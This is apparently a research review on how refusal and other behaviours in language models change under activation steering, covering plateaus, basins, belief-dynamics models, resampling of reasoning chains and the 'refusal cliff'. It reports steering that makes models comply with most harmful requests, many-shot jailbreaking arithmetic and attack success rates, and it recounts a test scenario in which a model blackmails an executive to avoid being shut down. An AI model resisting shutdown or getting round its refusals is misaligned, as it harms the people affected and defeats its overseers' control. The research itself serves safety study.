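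A steering vector is the closest equivalent of a universal perturbation. In Tülu-3-8B, the pooled direction of Bodin and colleagues made the model comply with an average of 95% of the harmful requests it had not already answered, and refuse nearly all of the harmless but alarming ones it had not already refused. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 92% and 98%. However, each prompt could flip at a different dose, while a universal perturbation has one fixed size. Distances to the boundary differ between prompts, and adjusting for them can help. When Finlayson and colleagues steered a model from English into Chinese, they chose the size of each push so that the activation landed in the basin for Chinese. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed size did.

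Azizi and colleagues measured how sharply the loss for a target token curves in different directions. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the condition, and the sharpest directions had almost no overlap with those along which natural activations vary most. The uneven curvature resembles the finding that the decision boundaries of image classifiers curve in only a few directions, but the loss is a curved function of the margin, so it bends along the gradient even if the boundary is flat.

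### Plateau-breaking angles

A plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation of an activation towards a given direction that changes later layers by more than a set threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used it in June 2026 to test whether models respond more readily to some directions than to mixtures of them. They expected this because a model that represents more features than it has dimensions would need to respond to each feature while suppressing interference between features.

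They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response as how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They started from 30 activations, called anchors, each taken from the last token of a five-token snippet of web text. They then took the median response across the anchors. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach. A single threshold for all pairs hadn't worked, because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once.

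The candidate directions were differences of means for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, honesty, refusal, natural languages and programming languages. Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 whose cosine was below 0.1. For each pair, they rotated towards a series of mixtures, described by a mixing angle φ that runs from 0 degrees for one pure direction to 90 degrees for the other. They then fitted the plateau-breaking angles α to

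(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

where α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions. If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction does, once the two directions' different sensitivities are taken into account. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards and mixtures need a larger rotation.

The size of the effect is easiest to see for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions. Setting φ to 45 degrees and α₁ = α₂ gives

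sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2.4 this is 1.06, so the sine of the angle needs to be only about 6% larger for the mixture than for a pure direction. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the even mixture breaks it at 32. The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for the mean exponents.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
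|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3% |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | under 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | under 1% |

Directions built from random pairs of texts are the most demanding control, because they differ from the concept directions only in that the paired texts have no concept in common. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean exponents for concept directions were between 2.24 and 2.63 across five other models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and different layers, thresholds and measures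 of change.

The effect therefore seems real but small. It might be larger for the features the models use, since a difference of means only approximates them. In a toy network with known features, the true directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, but directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them had exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6. Even with an exponent of 3.4, an even mixture would need a push only 15% larger.

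A high exponent alone doesn't show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They also note that plateaus might reflect a general robustness learned in training instead of error correction.

The main limitation for measuring behavioural boundaries is that the threshold is based on movement in a late layer rather than a change in behaviour. The anchors were fragments of web text, not requests that the model might refuse, so even the angle for the refusal direction isn't a distance to the boundary between refusing and complying. An experimenter would need to repeat the rotations on borderline requests, measuring the refusal margin instead of late-layer movement, to find out whether the plateau ends at the same angle at which the behaviour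 changes.

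## Testing whether the change is abrupt

If a slightly larger push takes a model from refusing 2% of the time to refusing 98% of the time, the change looks like a jump. The margin itself may jump because later layers pull states apart at a barrier, as the toy network does around zero. Or the margin may change steadily, and only the sigmoid function makes the change in probability look sudden. The margin's slope in the unedited model is a fair guide to the distance to the boundary only if the margin changes steadily.

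The test is to plot the log-odds, instead of the probability, against the size of the push and look for a straight line or a jump. In the table, a push of t units gives a margin of t − 6 in the steady case and 6 tanh(t − 6) in the case with a barrier.

| Push | Steady margin | Probability | Margin with a barrier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −4 | 2% | −6.0 | 0.2% |
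| 4 | −2 | 12% | −5.8 | 0.3% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% | −4.6 | 1% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | +1 | 73% | +4.6 | 99% |
| 8 | +2 | 88% | +5.8 | 99.7% |
| 10 | +4 | 98% | +6.0 | 99.8% |

Both probabilities follow an S-shaped curve. The most useful difference between the margins is at the start, where a push of 2 raises the steady margin by 2 but barely changes the other.

The steepness of the probability curve is a poor guide to whether the change is abrupt, because a margin that rises at a constant rate can also produce a steep curve. The log-odds have to rise by 4.4 to take a probability from 10% to 90%. This takes 4.4 units of movement if the margin has a constant slope of 1, but only 0.44 units if the slope is 10. Joad and colleagues found that refusal rates rose steeply along safety-related directions and more gradually along directions for incomplete requests or missing abilities. This difference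 may only mean that the margin has a larger slope along the safety directions.

Small samples can hide the difference too. Log-odds of −6 and −4 correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.8%, so 25 responses will usually contain no positive outcomes in either case. The experimenter therefore needs to calculate the log-odds from the model's logits or draw a very large sample.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a jump. Suppose every prompt jumps, but at a different push size, and these sizes follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The share of prompts that have flipped then follows a sigmoid, and the log-odds of that share form an exactly straight line. A straight line in averaged data therefore does not rule out a jump in every prompt, so each prompt needs its own curve.

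### Stable regions

The first evidence for barriers in language models came from interpolation experiments. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

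One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". The final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the activation moved at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, within which small changes to the activation have little effect on the output.

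They then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models gave almost straight lines. They measured the steepest slope for each pair separately, so the sharpening isn't a product of averaging.

Most of these measurements concern movement inside the model, which may not affect the choice between two outcomes. But for three pairs, Janiak and colleagues also plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' most likely next tokens, and it jumped in much the same way. This is the work's most direct evidence for a barrier, although it comes from a single model with 0.5 billion parameters.

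Later work has found the same pattern. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, describe long flat stretches with a rapid change in the middle. Janiak and colleagues reported that Gemma was an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they measured plateau-breaking angles.

### Barriers between natural activations

In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues examined these regions with a method they call a spherical probe. It works as follows:

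1. Take an activation x and a unit vector u at right angles to it.
2. Rotate x towards u and on through a full circle, keeping its norm constant.
3. Pass the point at each angle θ through a block of one or more layers, which gives an output η(θ).
4. Calculate the speed ‖dη/dθ‖, which is how far the output moves per unit of angle.

The block squeezes neighbouring states together where the speed is low and pulls them apart where it is high. The speed equals the norm of x times the Jacobian's growth factor along the circle, so a peak in speed is similar to the ridge that Storm and colleagues found along the boundary of their small classifiers.

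Finlayson and colleagues drew circles through pairs of activations from ordinary text in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The speed was low around each activation and peaked between the two. They call the low-speed areas basins and the peak a velocity barrier.

A control experiment tested whether any two vectors with realistic statistics would show the same pattern, using two kinds of synthetic activations. Gaussian activations came from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Shuffled activations were made by randomly exchanging the values of each coordinate among natural activations. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared a single basin, with no barrier between them. In 128 new pairs, barrier height distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation.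 A single layer did not produce a clear difference in speed, so the barrier seems to build up over several layers.

Single activations also differed in how their length changed across layers. Natural activations usually grow, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. A simple threshold on this growth separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997 at the best layer for each model, but was little better than guessing at some late layers. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. Giglemiani and colleagues had already found that synthetic activations in GPT-2 lacked the plateaus that surround real ones.

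These results are strong evidence that models respond differently to natural activations than to close imitations, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because speed also reflects changes that affect only the wording.

### Steering from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins of refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed the refusal direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then mapped how the layers stretched the activation space around each token of a response. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in one basin, and at many tokens there was a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the pattern was roughly reversed.

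They then moved the activation at the first token of the answer about the sky to the lowest-speed point in the refusal direction. The model refused, and the activations for the following tokens tended to fall in the refusal basins without further steering. They pushed the activation further than usual, but only at that one token position.

This illustration uses one benign and one harmful request, and it has no success rate. It also doesn't compare pushes that stop just before the barrier with pushes that just cross it, so the refusal might have come from the size of the push and had little to do with the barrier.

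In a much larger experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. When they removed the preceding text, activations in one basin generally produced English tokens and activations in the next basin produced Chinese ones. For their main test, they sized each push to land the activation at the deepest minimum in the Chinese direction. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, they assumed the model was already writing Chinese and did not push the activation.

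The table shows the most likely next token for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The remaining outputs, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

| Size of the push | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other pages: Chinese | Other pages: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
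| To the basin's minimum | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best size for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The earlier relative gains of 19% and 4% amount to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points over the tuned push on the other web pages. On Wikipedia, the gains were only about 0.6 and 1.0 points, but still statistically significant. The basin's minimum is therefore a useful guide to the size of a push, particularly on unfamiliar text, but the last row shows that the minimum is often not the best place to stop.

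### A model in which steering and evidence add up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a more exact form of the steady log-odds explanation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked models whether various statements were something the models would say, and measured the probability of whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They pushed the model towards the persona with up to 128 example answers in the prompt, a difference-of-means vector, or both.

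They treat the model's behaviour as a belief about whether the persona applies. Bayes' rule gives

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the model's tendency before it has read any examples. Call their logarithm b.

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the examples, all of which fit the persona. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. But earlier research found diminishing returns, so suppose the nth example adds An^(−k), with k between 0 and 1. The sum over N examples is approximately

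A/(1 − k) · N^(1−k)

or cN^(1−k), where c = A/(1 − k).

For steering, suppose the log-odds depend on the activation h through a linear function, w · h plus a constant. Adding m times the steering vector d raises them by m(w · d), or am, where a = w · d. Altogether,

log-odds = am + b + cN^(1−k)

The boundary is where the log-odds are zero, which gives the number of examples needed to reach it:

N* = (−(am + b)/c)^(1/(1−k))

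With a = 2, b = −6, c = 1 and k = 0.5, this simplifies to N* = (6 − 2m)². The crossing is at 36 examples without steering, 16 when m = 1 and 4 when m = 2. At m = 3, the model is on the boundary without any examples. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

| Examples | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
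| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Raising m from 0 to 1 has little effect when there are no examples, but with 16 examples it brings the model to the boundary. The same arithmetic applies to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of the model giving harmful answers. Anything else that raises the log-odds would reduce the number of examples the attacker needs.

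### How well the belief model fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, c and k separately for each model and persona. They used 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, and averaged the probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples at each setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fit, averaged over five personas. The correlation for the crossing points was 0.97.

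The results were similar in other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossings. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.97 for both. Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 for probabilities, although it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, so there was nothing for the formula to predict.

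A high correlation between probabilities doesn't establish that the log-odds follow a straight line. In the comparison at the start of this section, the steady and barrier probabilities have a correlation of 0.98 across the whole-number pushes from 0 to 12, because most of the values are near 0 or 1, where the two curves agree. Averaging over 100 sequences could also have smoothed out jumps that happened at different places. Bigelow and colleagues do show convincingly that a simple formula can predict where average behaviour will flip, which is useful even if the individual flips are abrupt.

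Measuring the log-odds directly is a better test. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B along directions for psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts, and compared the probabilities of matched pairs of answers, one expressing the concept and one its opposite. The log-odds rose almost linearly for small pushes, then bent and levelled off as the pushes grew.

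Xu and colleagues model the curve as

log-odds = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

Here α, β and b are constants, and D(m) is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as steering moves the activation away from natural states. The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But D(m) alone has six adjustable parameters, and the whole formula has nine, so a close fit to a smooth curve isn't surprising. The straight stretch near zero is more informative than the fit, because a barrier some distance away should leave the log-odds flat there.

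### Whether the two accounts conflict

Near the unedited state, Janiak and colleagues found a flat stretch, whereas Xu and colleagues found a slope. One likely reason is that they edited different layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the edit from the measurement. Janiak and colleagues edited the activation after the first layer, and found a smoother change when they edited the seventh instead. Xu and colleagues steered Qwen at layer 14, and Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama at layer 12, so fewer layers remained to flatten the response.

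The outcomes also differed in kind, since the book passages were unrelated, whereas "Yes" and "No" are alternative answers to the same question. Janiak and colleagues saw almost straight lines between similar prompts, so a model might have barriers between unrelated contexts but log-odds that change steadily between two answers within one context.

Both accounts could be true of the same push, because speed combines movement in all directions while a margin depends mainly on movement in a few. For example, a later activation could jump in thousands of coordinates that affect topic or style, while the few that affect the decision change steadily.

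It is still unclear whether refusal changes abruptly. The maps by Finlayson and colleagues show basins but not log-odds, and the curves by Joad and colleagues show average refusal rates. A better test would measure the refusal margin for individual borderline requests at about 20 push sizes, at both an early and a middle layer. The experimenter could fit a straight line and a step to part of each curve and see which better predicts the remaining points. They would then have to check full responses to confirm the crossing between refusal and compliance.

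### How later layers undo a push

A plateau requires something that cancels small pushes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism by comparing the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to partly reverse the previous layer's update. The average cosine between successive updates was about −0.2, much further from zero than expected by chance. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi models, and in OLMo it developed during pretraining.

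Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of a layer's contribution to check whether the next layer was responding to it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, especially early in the model.

Layers corrected pushes along only some directions. For a given direction, let λ be the change the next layer makes along that direction in response to a small push of one unit, so that 1 + λ units of the push remain after the layer. Among the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, the values of λ clustered around −1, which cancels the push completely, and around +0.5, which makes it 50% larger. By coincidence, the toy network has the same values, with −1 at its two stable points and +0.5 at the boundary between them.

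Correction doesn't necessarily create a barrier. If later layers always remove 80% of a push, a push of 4 units leaves 0.8 and a push of 8 leaves 1.6, so the log-odds can still follow a straight line with a smaller slope. If they can instead remove up to 5 units, a push of 4 leaves nothing and a push of 8 leaves 3, which produces a plateau with an edge.

Patrawala and colleagues found that the opposition between layers grew roughly linearly as they scaled a contribution from zero to double its normal size, and began to weaken beyond that. They suggest that this is why steering often needs such large pushes. That is plausible, but they scaled the model's own contributions, and a steering vector may point in a direction that the next layer doesn't oppose.

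### Pushes that leave the range of natural states

Bigelow and colleagues found that the effect of steering was approximately linear for strengths between −1 and 1. But at much larger strengths, the probability of an answer that fitted the persona moved towards 50%, even after many examples.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* offers an explanation by proving that, as a push at every token position grows without limit, the logits come to depend only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. This happens because of the same normalisation that makes long pushes in a straight line hard to interpret. In the persona tests, the answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model that ignored the question and said "Yes" 90% of the time would still match the persona on 50% of them on average. An experimenter who saw only that average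 might mistake this for a model at the decision boundary.

Activations can leave the natural range well before that point. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied steering a model's predictions towards a target distribution with a different mean. The activations for different means lay along a curve, and steering in a straight line produced predictions that matched the target poorly, while following the curve kept them closer. As a simple illustration, if two activations of norm 100 are 90 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them has a norm of only 71, so it lies 29 units inside the arc that joins them.

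An unnatural activation may still be harmless. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that the dangerous edits are those that activate dormant pathways. The paper compares an edited activation with natural ones from the class the edit is meant to produce. For refusal, this means comparing a steered activation with activations from real refusals at the same layer and token position. A steered activation could look ordinary compared with activations from all the text a model processes and still be unlike any that occur when the model refuses.

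## Finding the point in a response where the outcome is decided

A chat model that answers immediately usually settles on refusing or complying within its first few tokens, so Howard and colleagues check for a refusal by generating only the opening of a response. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. To study its activations near the boundary, an experimenter first has to find where in the text the outcome is still open, usually by generating the rest of the response many times from different points in the text.

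### Resampling from prefixes

The method has four steps:

1. Generate one response, called the base path.
2. Cut it at successive points, such as the end of each sentence. The text before a cut is a prefix.
3. Generate many new continuations from each prefix and label the outcome of each one.
4. Plot the share of each outcome against the position of the cut.

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time. An experimenter cuts a six-sentence chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and generates 100 continuations from each point.

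| Text kept | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Request only | 50% |
| 1 sentence | 53% |
| 2 sentences | 48% |
| 3 sentences | 50% |
| 4 sentences | 95% |
| 5 sentences | 96% |
| 6 sentences | 97% |

The fourth sentence raises the refusal rate from 50% to 95%, and the log-odds from 0 to 2.9. The other changes are within sampling error. Even if the model states in the sixth sentence that it will refuse, that sentence barely changes the refusal rate, because refusal was already nearly certain.

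The refusal rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the rate is 50% before the fourth sentence of the base path and 95% after it. If the model writes something equivalent to that sentence half the time, the alternatives must lead to refusal in 5% of cases. If it does so only 10% of the time, the alternatives must lead to refusal in 45% of cases, and the fourth sentence was an unusual continuation.

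The same averaging means that the squared changes in the refusal probability add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the starting probability. This holds if the experimenter samples the base path in the same way as the continuations and the finished text leaves no doubt about the outcome. For p = 0.5, the average total is 0.25. One jump of 50 percentage points gives that total, but so do 100 steps of 5 points, so the outcome may be decided in one step or gradually.

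The main drawback is the number of tokens the method requires. With K cuts, S continuations from each and a response of L tokens, it takes roughly K × S × L/2 tokens, since the average continuation is about half as long as the response. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used 100 continuations per sentence on responses that averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. By this formula, one such response takes about 30 million tokens, and cutting after every token would take almost 900 million. Ten continuations per sentence would take only 3 million, but the standard error would be 16 percentage points when two outcomes are equally likely.

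### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to find forking tokens, whose choice largely determines how the rest of a response turns out. They resampled GPT-3.5's responses at every token, generating 30 continuations for each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. This took about 1 million tokens per response.

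Their statistical test measures how far the outcome distribution at each token is from the distribution at the start of the response. It then compares a single straight trend in this distance with several segments with separate trends. They counted a response as having a change point if the test found at least one change to be more than nine times as probable as no change.

| Task | Responses with a change point |
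|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| Maths problems with free answers | 27% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |

In one response, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote that the actress born on that date was Mia Sara. From then on, nearly every continuation gave Mia Sara as the final answer. In some other responses, the likely answer changed at a less obvious place, such as an opening bracket in a maths problem.

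With only thirty continuations, chance can produce some apparent forks. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 continuations per token for two questions. Most of the jitter disappeared, leaving curves that were smooth except at a few sharp forks. Differences between independent batches shrank with the square root of the sample size, as sampling error does.

They also used 1.77 billion tokens to analyse two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, and developed a method that needs fewer tokens. It locates the change points and averages neighbouring positions between them, which made 30 continuations per position about as accurate as 100. However, the averaging didn't help at the largest forks, which matter most for finding a boundary. Resampling at fewer positions also saves tokens, but near forks the error was more than twice as large when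 resampling every 16 tokens as when resampling every four.

Finding out whether a choice of token matters requires looking at the continuations. Looking only for tokens where the model's next-token probabilities are spread over several options would take far less computation, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that the options may be interchangeable, as when the probability is split between "company" and "company's".

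Forks also connect resampling to the study of activations. The text so far determines a model's activations, apart from rounding noise, so chance can affect the outcome only through which tokens are sampled. If two tokens are almost equally likely at a fork, a small change to the activations can switch which one is more likely and so change the rest of the response.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, give three examples from maths problems. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always choose the most probable token, and reduced by 35% the component of its final activation along a direction that favours common tokens. In one problem, a boy and four invited friends share 75 cookies. The unedited model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then divided by four. The edited model wrote "invited", counted the boy as well and correctly divided by five.

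In all three examples, the unedited model already ranked the better token second or third. Liu and colleagues call the examples illustrative, and they applied the edit at every token. A stronger test would apply the edit only at the fork and compare the result with that of the same edit at other tokens. Finlayson and colleagues produced a refusal by steering a single token position, so editing one position can be enough to change the outcome.

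### Editing a sentence and resampling it

Bogdan and colleagues resampled by sentence because sentences correspond more closely to steps of reasoning. They took 20 responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to ten maths problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each sentence, they compared the final answers that followed it with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

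importance = Σₐ q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a))

where p(a) is the probability of answer a after the original sentence and q(a) is its probability after a replacement. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Requiring replacements to differ in meaning from the original sentence greatly changes the importance score. In the invented example, suppose half of the resampled sentences say the same thing as the original. The importance is 0.83 when the original's 95% refusal rate is compared with the 50% rate for all resampled sentences, and 2.65 when it is compared with the 5% rate for those that mean something else.

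Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The chain of thought was leading to the wrong answer, 20, until the model proposed in the thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Accuracy then rose sharply, long before the model had worked out the correct answer, 19. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, missed the importance of this sentence because the model had not yet done the calculation.

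In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with the seemingly simpler method of inserting a sentence and observing the effect. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Starting from chains of thought that led to blackmail, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. To resample, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the intended idea.

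The inserted sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects were more similar. Inserted sentences changed the model's plan in the next few words in 62–65% of cases, and resampled ones did so in 67%. The model may therefore have returned to its earlier plan more often after an insertion than after a resampling.

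A doubt that arises naturally may be more specific than a handwritten one, so the comparison between them is imperfect. Still, inserting text has the same weakness as pushing an activation outside its natural range. Both test how the model reacts to something it would not have produced, which may reveal little about how it normally reaches an outcome.

Deleting a sentence has a different problem, since the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed absent. Statements about self-preservation, which read like a motive, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect on that choice.

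Some outcomes have no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a model hints towards wrong answers on 40 multiple-choice questions and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, as if many slightly biased steps had added up.

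### When reasoning models settle on refusing

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied resampling to refusal. They had found, by sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, that the prompt alone doesn't determine the outcome. The table gives each model's results on the original 1,946 prompts and another 500 borderline ones. Scores run from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, and the last two columns give their standard deviation, averaged over prompts.

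| Model | Mean score | Spread over all answers | Spread with the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models. Part of this drop would occur even if the chain had no influence, because five answers often miss a rare outcome that shows up among 25. If 4% of a prompt's answers complied regardless of the chain, the average standard deviation would be about 0.15 over 25 answers and 0.075 over five. This effect is too small to explain the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

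Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, two of the DeepSeek Llama model's five chains led to full compliance in all ten new continuations, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 prompts per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain, and generated ten continuations from the end of each sentence in the chain. In the DeepSeek Llama model, the outcome was largely settled early, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, uncertainty about the outcome declined more gradually, both on average and in individual chains.

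To test the effect of the first sentence directly, the researchers started the DeepSeek Llama model's reasoning with different opening sentences from its earlier chains of thought and generated 15 continuations from each. They repeated this with the DeepSeek Qwen model. The table gives the mean scores for five openings with similar meanings, all responding to the same harmful request.

| Opening | DeepSeek Llama | DeepSeek Qwen |
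|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The openings differed mainly in how they framed the request. They came from the model's own chains for that request, so at least in the Llama model they avoid the main weakness of handwritten insertions. Yamaguchi and colleagues report 28 openings across six prompts. The two models' mean scores were on the same side of 0.5 for 23 of them, and the other five all had intermediate scores in the Llama model. These examples show that the first sentence can settle the outcome, but not how often it does, because the prompts were chosen for their mixed outcomes.

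Both DeepSeek models learned to reason by imitating text from the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which may be why they respond to the same openings. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety rules through reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. That would fit the results, but the models also differ in size, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

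### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, place the critical point at the other end of the reasoning chain. They trained a logistic probe on last-layer activations to predict whether a model would refuse, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Models with better safety behaviour had little or no cliff.

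Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small share of the models' attention heads, the separate units within each attention module. Disabling 3% of the heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. They concluded that these models recognise harmful requests and are set to refuse them, but that something suppresses the refusal at the end.

They also proposed a repair. They measured how far the refusal score fell from its plateau to the end of the reasoning for each of about 40,000 safety-training examples, then fine-tuned the models on only the 700 examples with the largest falls.

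| Share of attacks that succeeded | Before | After 700 examples | After all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, direct requests | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B, disguised requests | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B, direct requests | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B, disguised requests | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The repair achieved most of the benefit with under 2% of the data. It also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a reasoning benchmark, by only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 for the full dataset. However, the comparison didn't include a repair using 700 randomly chosen examples, so the cliff may have little to do with why so few examples were enough. It also didn't measure whether the repaired models refused more harmless requests.

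### Whether a probe score measures a decision

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the DeepSeek Llama model's reasoning often determined the outcome, while Yin and colleagues found a sharp drop in a probe's refusal score at the end of the same model's reasoning. The studies used different prompts and, more importantly, measured different things. Resampling, used in the first study, estimates how likely a refusal is given the text so far, whereas the probe in the second measures how closely an activation resembles those in its training set that came with refusals.

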